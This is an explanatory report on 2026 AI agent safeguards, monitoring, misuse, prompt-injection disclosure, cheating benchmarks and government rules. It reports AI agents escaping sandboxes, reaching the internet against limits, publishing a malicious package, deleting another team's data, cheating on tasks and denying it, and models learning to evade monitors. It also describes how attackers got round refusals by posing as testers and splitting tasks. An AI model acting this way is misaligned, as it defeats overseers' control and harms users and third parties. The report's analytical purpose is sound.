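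Some of the changes take very little effort. Anthropic and AISI now check that a task has a solution within the rules. Anthropic also wants testers to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The claim in Anthropic's own prompt was false, which gave the models a reason to think the internet they found was fake.

The largest change is real-time monitoring. Before July, the testers mostly relied on general security alerts or looked at transcripts afterward. Anthropic's new classifier checks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is also introducing monitors that can block an action as it happens.

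OpenAI has models read the agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

A response within an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed most of a day to gain wide access, but too slow for Mythos 5's package, which ran on 15 systems despite being online for less than an hour. When harm happens this quickly, a monitor has to block the action itself without stopping too much legitimate work.

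A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it during training may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the version of the monitor it uses in training for this reason.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company plans to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches behavior like the false tip. Until then, it can't test internally how its models behave on the live web, where its customers already use them.

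## Misuse of agents by their own users

Some users want an agent to break into other people's systems. Like the departing employee in the mailbox example, they will approve every confirmation request. Least privilege doesn't help either if they run the agent on their own machine and decide what it can reach. The remaining guardrails are the developer's choices about how to train the model, what to filter, and who gets an account.

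### How the layers fit together

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, explains how the company prepared to release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It described four kinds of protection against users who want that for the wrong reasons:

- **Refusal training** teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
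- **Misuse classifiers** check the conversation from outside the model. Some of OpenAI's are "activation classifiers", which read the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.
- **Account monitoring** looks for abuse across conversations, partly after the fact. If OpenAI considers an account risky, the model refuses a broader range of requests from it.
- **Restricted access** reserves Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for approved users, at first a small group of testers and later defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue.

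One layer of safeguards isn't enough, because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its systems, needs the same exploit as a criminal. An attacker can also split a job into steps that each look harmless.

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, that asked for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an attack takes ten separate requests, the attacker rewords each one until it gets through, and every try has the same chance of success. The attacker would then need about 24 tries on average with Sol and 118 with Astra. A patient person could manage either, but about 108 refused hacking requests on one account are much easier to notice than 14, so better refusals also make account monitoring more useful.

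Detecting attackers by their refused requests fails if they find a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, because few requests would then be refused. OpenAI uses automated attackers to try to find these jailbreaks before criminals do.

The 91.5% figure covers only attacks, and OpenAI published no comparable figure for legitimate requests. It warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wants in the long term, and that they might slow or stop defensive security work, long-running tasks, and even work with no obvious connection to security.

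### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic applies different safeguards to different customers. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" as Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. The group gets access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders, which it runs with the US government.

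Fable's misuse filters, described earlier, send flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The flagged categories include certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This is gentler than a refusal because a user whose harmless question is flagged gets a worse answer instead of none.

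Anthropic tuned the filters to err on the side of caution and said that fewer than 5% of sessions on average involved a handover, SecurityBrief Asia reported. Real misuse is probably much rarer. If one session in 10,000 were an attempt at misuse (an invented figure) and the filters caught every one, a 5% handover rate would mean 500 handovers for each real attempt. Anthropic couldn't reasonably ban people for a handover alone. It needs to see a pattern of behavior, which requires records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the company keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, with no way to opt out.

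Most users will rarely notice the filters, but people who work in security will encounter them more often because they regularly ask about exploits. In the coding-agent tests described earlier, which were full of attacks, the filters redirected 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to the older model.

Restricted access avoids much of this because it depends on who the user is rather than what the request looks like. Approved users get a model with fewer filters, so a stolen account would be valuable. Vetting users also doesn't change how the model itself behaves. During tests with its filters off, Mythos 5 published a malicious package and pressed a stranger to accept bad code, though nobody running the tests wanted it to.

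Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some security experts doubted Fable 5's guardrails would be sufficient.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-known case of misuse, attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded at a handful of them. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, and its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

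The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools. The agent mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation. This confirmation step worked as intended, but the person giving approval was an attacker.

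The group got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defenses, and by breaking the operation into small technical tasks whose purpose wasn't obvious. Anthropic detected the activity through account monitoring, banned the accounts and notified victims, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

Anthropic could see the prompts and tool calls, so it had direct evidence that an AI agent was doing the work. It also cited request rates that no human could have reached. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust because the report included no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could check. The figure of 80–90% of the work is also hard to interpret, because an agent that tries a thousand passwords does a lot of work but contributes little of the skill. Claude also made things up, at times reporting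 credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC based this on incidents that organizations in several sectors had reported. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that give a language model hacking tools and run it in a loop. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorized testing.

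The most prominent framework is ARTEX, which was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The NCSC assessed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, though the speed, cost and persistence of the activity had changed. The activity was also noisy, which makes it easy to detect for now.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that a surge in newly discovered software flaws had not yet brought a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using agents to exploit older flaws. Some of the "marked rise" may also reflect better recognition, because the FBI had sent out a description of ARTEX on November 13, between the two statements.

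The FBI broadened that warning on December 5 in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. (An executive order told agencies to call AI "super intelligence.") The FBI did not name the victims or culprits. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

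Unlike Anthropic, the FBI couldn't read the attackers' prompts. It drew on victims' reports and its own investigations, and it inferred the use of AI from traces:

- The attacker makes decisions faster than a person could.
- Failed requests come back quickly in a modified form.
- The attacker puts newly discovered credentials to use.
- The word "artex" appears in file names or in the label a program sends to identify itself, as in "artex-auth-pentest".

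Of these signs, speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts are fast too. Retrying a failed request with an intelligent change is stronger evidence, because a simple script would repeat the request or give up. The label is nearly conclusive when it appears, but the FBI warns that attackers may alter it, so it will mostly identify careless attackers. The FBI also published about 100 network addresses that other defenders can compare with their own records.

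This evidence doesn't show how many attacks occurred or in what share of them AI was decisive, but it is relevant to guardrails. The NCSC found that attackers combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller gives strangers access to a commercial model through accounts the reseller controls. If the developer bans one account, the reseller can presumably open another. One account may also carry requests from many people, which makes it harder to see a pattern in any one person's behavior.

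Removing the attack software hasn't worked well either. GitHub took ARTEX down on October 8, but that didn't stop people from getting it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels in web-crawl data through late November, 90% of which had first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

### Models without a gatekeeper

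Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model the way the owner of a closed model can cut off a reseller. The user can run it on a private machine with the same frameworks, out of reach of classifiers, monitoring and bans. The downloaded model includes its refusal training, but according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

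Users often don't need sophisticated techniques to get a model to help with hacking. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, does have safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and results from simple techniques don't show how Claude would do against a determined attacker, but the difference is still very large.

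Guardrails against hijacking fare better on open models than refusals do. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits but seemed potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. Criminals have good reason to remove a model's refusals, whereas honest users want protection from prompt injection and have no reason to remove it.

Open weights also have advantages for defenders. According to AISI, defenders can host an open-weight model privately and adapt it to particular tasks, and no provider can change or withdraw it. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its own defense.

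How much a closed developer's guardrails achieve therefore depends on how far open models lag behind.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

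The Epoch AI estimate comes from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), which uses an index of cybersecurity scores. In the last row, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model whose weights anyone could download in November with one that Anthropic released only to approved users in June.

The methods differ, so the table doesn't show a trend. AISI's simulated networks in July also had no active defenders, and GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through a 32-step attack on one of them. But attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the comparable Claude models.

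### What a delay of six months is worth

A delay helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw protects people only after someone writes a fix and users install it.

Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate, and each fix takes two months to reach users. A six-month head start lets them close the flaws they find in the first four months, while a four-month head start covers only those from the first two. Shortening the head start by a third therefore halves the number of flaws they can close in time, and with a two-month head start they could close none.

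Publishing a fix can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. It worked backward from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing for each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. The period between publishing a fix and installing it is therefore now dangerous, even when defenders find the flaw first. Shipping fixes faster would shorten that period.

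Restricting a model can't keep an ability from criminals permanently, but a delay of several months is long enough to repair a lot of software, and the lead lasts for as long as closed models keep improving at a similar pace. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos. Defenders have to be able to use the better model, so every false alarm that blocks a legitimate security team wastes part of the lead.

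The NCSC says that standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has actually seen. Its examples include forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. Organizations could have fixed these problems years ago without Mythos, and another six months will help only those that start looking for them.

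## Surveys of what developers test and disclose

Most of the test results described so far come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Surveys of many developers show that these two companies publish far more about their agents than most others do. Some surveys count what developers have published, while others run the same test on every company's models.

### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index is a public database run by academic researchers. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge led the latest edition, which came out in February 2026 and covers 30 agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and emails with developers. They let developers comment on the entries, had GPT-5.2 search the web for mistakes, and checked its suggestions by hand.

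Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports that 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information about outside testing. The researchers classed 13 of the agents as having frontier levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. If those four are among the five agents with internal results, as seems likely, only one of the 17 less autonomous agents had any. The most autonomous agents therefore seem better documented, though the four with evaluations all come from three very large companies.

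The developers of many of the other products use models from those companies and can point to the model's system card. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer objects that this lets developers "tick the AI safety box" while revealing little about the agent built on top. An agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does. EchoLeak, for example, exploited flaws in Copilot's software that a test of the model alone would probably have missed.

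The Index measures what developers publish, not what they test. A company that tests thoroughly but shows the results only to its customers counts the same as one that never tests, while a company that publishes a single flattering result gets credit for disclosure. The researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields (about 15%), and these gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with the systems around them. Developers evidently had time to document their products, so the safety omissions seem deliberate.

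Counts like these also go out of date quickly. The researchers found published security incidents for only five agents, and prompt injection weaknesses for two of those. Six months later, Zenity demonstrated takeovers of five browser agents at one conference.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, had already found ample information about what agents could do but little about their safety. The second edition found the same imbalance a year later, but it covered a different set of agents, so comparing the two editions' counts doesn't measure a trend.

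The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes agents as riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. It also warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Because the review depends on what developers and outside researchers publish, it can't fill the gaps that Staufer's team found.

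### What system cards include about prompt injection

The companies that do publish results publish different ones. Early in 2026 VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had disclosed about their latest models. The last column of the table below adds OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates | Separate rates for each surface, such as coding or computer use | Benchmark scores only | Improvement over earlier models only | An average over the scenarios of Gray Swan's benchmark |
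| Repeated attempts | 1 to 200 | Not published | Not published | Up to 15 |
| Safeguards | Results with and without | No comparison | No comparison | Result with safeguards on |
| Evasion of monitors | Published | Not published | Not published | Published |

VentureBeat's comparison was therefore out of date for OpenAI by the autumn. OpenAI's card for Astra has about two pages on prompt injection and about a dozen on whether the model can evade monitors, according to its contents list. Anthropic's September card still had more detail on injection, including the coding-agent results with and without probes.

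Each of these details can change a buyer's conclusion. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards. When it was used as a computer-use agent, safeguards lowered attackers' success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Publishing only the coding result, though accurate, would have misled anyone planning to use the model for office work.

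Developers also change what they measure. By early 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting results for direct injection, where the attacker writes the prompt, because it considered attacks hidden in outside content (indirect injection) more relevant to businesses. The reasoning is sound, but the change makes it harder to compare Anthropic's models from year to year. OpenAI still reports both. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October update gave GPT-6 Sol 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for resisting indirect injection, so a combined score would have hidden most of the weakness that matters for agents.

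OpenAI and Anthropic have both continued to cover prompt injection in their more recent system cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from late October, has a section on it, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's November card does too.

A yes-or-no survey would miss most of these differences. Google named four outside organizations that tested Gemini 3, so it would get full marks for third-party testing, but it published no absolute attack success rates. OpenAI reported in its first GPT-5 card that over 400 outside testers had done more than 5,000 hours of work, which doesn't show how often they succeeded.

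Publishing test results can also make a company look bad. A customer who compared Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 with Google's description of Gemini 3 as "our most secure model yet" might well have chosen Gemini. The published figures gave no basis for that choice, since Google hadn't released comparable ones. If customers behave this way, developers have a reason to publish less.

### A rating of 100 agents

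The AI Risk Quadrant, a review of 100 commercial and publicly available agents, tried to rate products whether or not their makers had published test results. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported in June that the review scored each agent on how many ways an attacker could reach it, how much damage it could do if hijacked, and what defenses it had. Only 11% were classed as "Fortified Leaders", which have a large attack surface but strong defenses.

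Tech Times' full headline wrongly described these as the only agents that "survive" a hostile document. The scores describe the conditions for an attack, and an 11% share of one category isn't a success rate in a test. An agent that can only read a calendar would fall outside the group because few attackers can reach it, although hijacking it would achieve very little.

The review rated coding and computer-use agents as the riskiest, with the widest access and the weakest defenses. In Staufer's survey, all four highly autonomous agents with published evaluations are coding or computer-use agents. Both findings can be true, because a developer can carefully document a weak defense, and many other products in these categories come from companies that publish nothing. However, the review's June ratings predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both resist injections much better than the models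 they replaced.

Tech Times also cites BeSafe-Bench, in which none of 13 agents completed even 40% of the tasks while respecting every safety constraint. This figure is useful to someone who needs the work done safely, but it measures ability and safety together. An agent that did nothing would score zero, and so would one that finished every task by breaking the rules.

### Gray Swan's tests of cheating

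On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

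*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

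| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, but the order of neighboring models is less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is close to the result for the best Gemini 4 model. Models from the same company also differ widely. A single grade for Google would hide the difference between 8.0% and 62.8%. This is a drawback of surveys such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an independent panel grades companies.

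*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July, AISI found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on hacking tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. This doesn't contradict Gray Swan's low rates, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 98% chance of cheating at least once in 500 independent runs. Models may also cheat more often on hacking tasks than on office work.

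A benchmark's results also depend on which shortcuts it offers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents chances to skip a verification step, guess an answer from surrounding data, or alter the function that evaluates them. At least one of the 13 models tested never took any of these shortcuts. That model might still delete another team's file, because none of these shortcuts tests for that.

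Cheating is a reasonable test of unsanctioned actions, because it can cause harm that an honest user would also suffer, such as a deleted file. But an agent that fools a scorer may only have produced bad work, and the average weights this the same as destroying someone's data. The scores also measure the models rather than finished products, which might run the agent in a sandbox or ask the user before deleting a shared file.

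The cheating scores don't cover hijacking either, which Gray Swan tests separately. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on that test, with a 2.3% and 2.5% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google gave no absolute rates for Gemini 3, but that would have been a poor guide to how well its Gemini 4 models resist hijacking. Only Google's position flipped between the two tests, though Faisal writes that the leaderboard "flips". The Claude models came close behind Gemini on hijacking, and open-weight models did badly on both tests. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of being hijacked, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%.

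### The testers' own interests

Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls the results under a written conflict-of-interest policy. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use its benchmark in their system cards. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test.

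None of this shows that the results are biased. Google's lead on injection is some evidence against bias, as is the poor result for Nvidia, which is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks. But developers who regularly use Gray Swan's tests may have learned to train against the kinds of attack it favors. Gray Swan publishes its scores for each model and environment but keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests to check the results.

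Companies that sell protection have the opposite incentive, since a frightening result helps them find customers. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November comparison of models doing office tasks, advertises the highest attack success rates on models from every provider. High rates can come from skillful attackers, and a test with weak attacks would be useless. But a firm that competes to report the highest rate has little reason to ask how likely such attacks are in ordinary use. PromptArmor also says its benchmark is the only known one with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. That may have been true in November, but Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate for the same model suggests it no longer is.

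## What governments have required

Companies publish most of these results by choice, but laws have begun to require some disclosure. People often confuse three kinds of legal duty, which would affect the mailbox agent's developer differently. A duty to publish a safety framework would require the developer to describe how it assesses and limits serious risks. A duty to report incidents would require it to tell an authority if the agent forwarded a confidential thread. A technical requirement would make it build a particular guardrail, such as a confirmation step before the agent forwards anything.

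California already requires safety frameworks and incident reports from the largest AI developers, but hardly any law requires a particular guardrail for agents. Most official advice on how to build guardrails is voluntary.

| Instrument | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents | Build particular guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Required | Required | No |
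| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Required | Required | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Framework goes to the regulator, under a voluntary code | Required | Must reduce risks, by methods the developer chooses |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | No | Required | Human oversight and resistance to attack |
| White House directive, October 2026 | No | Demanded, with no stated penalty | "Concrete safeguards", unspecified |
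| US agencies' key practices, October 2026 | No | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework for agents, January 2026 | No | No | Voluntary |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI services | No | Required for illegal use | Must act against illegal use |

### State laws on the largest developers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

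SB 53 sets no standard for the guardrails in a framework. The developer decides what to promise, and California can penalize it for breaking those promises. A company with a detailed, cautious framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework, which gives companies a reason to be vague. The developer can weaken its promises later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

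SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, so part of a system card is now compulsory. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers can still leave out attack success rates for an email agent, because these have little to do with incidents on that scale.

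The reporting duty is also narrow, and would not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents that count involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

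New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was amended to follow SB 53 closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Federal power over releases

President Trump signed the order that set federal policy on the most capable models on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts its firm deadlines on federal agencies, which had 30 days to start strengthening their own computer defenses. For developers it sets up a voluntary framework:

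1. Federal agencies test a model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The period in the order's third step runs before selected partners get early access, which may be well before a public launch. News reports often simplify this step to 30 days before release.

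The benchmark measures what a model can do, and nothing in the order requires a guardrail. Two models that were equally good at hacking would be covered equally, even if one resisted every prompt injection and the other obeyed them all. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers, which targets users and places no new duty on developers.

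The order also states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The legal journal Just Security argues that the order couldn't have, because the president cited no statute that would support a licensing system and courts would quickly block one.

Ten days later the government used another method, export controls, to stop a release. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed them on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. American customers also lost access, presumably because Anthropic couldn't quickly separate them from foreign ones. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

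Unlike the June order, export controls rest on an act of Congress and carry criminal penalties. They are the strongest power in this record that any government has used against an AI developer, but they are a crude way to improve guardrails because they limit who can use a model without changing what an agent may do for the remaining users.

On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration had not issued a formal order, and agencies still had more than a month to finish designing the voluntary framework.

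An October analysis in Lawfare and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both call the result a de facto licensing system. That seems a fair description of June, when a developer that had just watched a competitor lose its two best models would have thought hard before declining a request. But a real license has published conditions, and the administration kept its framework secret after reportedly finishing it in early August. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also covers that decision. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. If the framework contains conditions about guardrails, the public can't check whether anyone meets them.

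### The October directive

The administration's next step was another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. At the White House that day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

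On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, issued a statement to all AI companies. They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm, and put "concrete safeguards" in place, and they called this process "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the statement in full.

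The statement named no penalty and didn't explain how the government would enforce it. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. But one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving customers. The Commerce Department could also use export controls again. Companies therefore have reason to comply, but a company that defied the statement by keeping quiet about an incident would not obviously be breaking any law. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, accurately calls it a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI firms, but the word "directive" suggests more legal force than the statement has.

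"Immediately" is also vague. Anthropic discovered the visa applications and related incidents in late September and took more than a week to report them. If they had counted as critical safety incidents, the report would probably have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. All of these deadlines run from when the company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly and discovers an incident months late can still report it on time.

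The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

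Emergent, which sells an AI app builder, reports in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* that the task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This report is weak evidence for such a large change.

### Federal guidance on guardrails

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on October 16, 2026, is the most detailed federal text on guardrails for agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it with the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. NIST's part came from CAISI, its center for AI standards, which had asked the public in January for information on securing agents and started an initiative on agent standards in February.

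The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. Among its recommended controls are:

- Apply least privilege to each agent.
- Limit its network access to an approved list where possible, and send that traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Restrict communication between agents to intended channels.
- State the limits of the task clearly in the agent's instructions.
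- Build ways to block or shut down an agent quickly.
- Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

Several of these match the summer's failures. Agents took over OpenAI's package mirror, which was a kind of gateway. An approved list alone would not have prevented this, so the last recommendation may be the most important.

The agencies also introduce the term "control incident". It covers serious "uninstructed" behavior by an agent that undermines human oversight or the limits its operator set on the task. An incident can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The visa applications would probably count, and so would the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in May. If the practices had existed then and OpenAI had followed them, the government might have heard about the problem almost two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

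"Uninstructed" excludes anything an outsider made the agent do. A footnote gives prompt injection as an example, so EchoLeak would not count as a control incident, and neither would a case in which an agent followed a criminal user's instructions. The definition covers unsanctioned actions and leaves hijacking and misuse to ordinary cybersecurity rules. This distinction is sensible for finding causes, but a company could have trouble classifying a case quickly, because investigators may need days to determine from logs whether hidden text influenced the agent.

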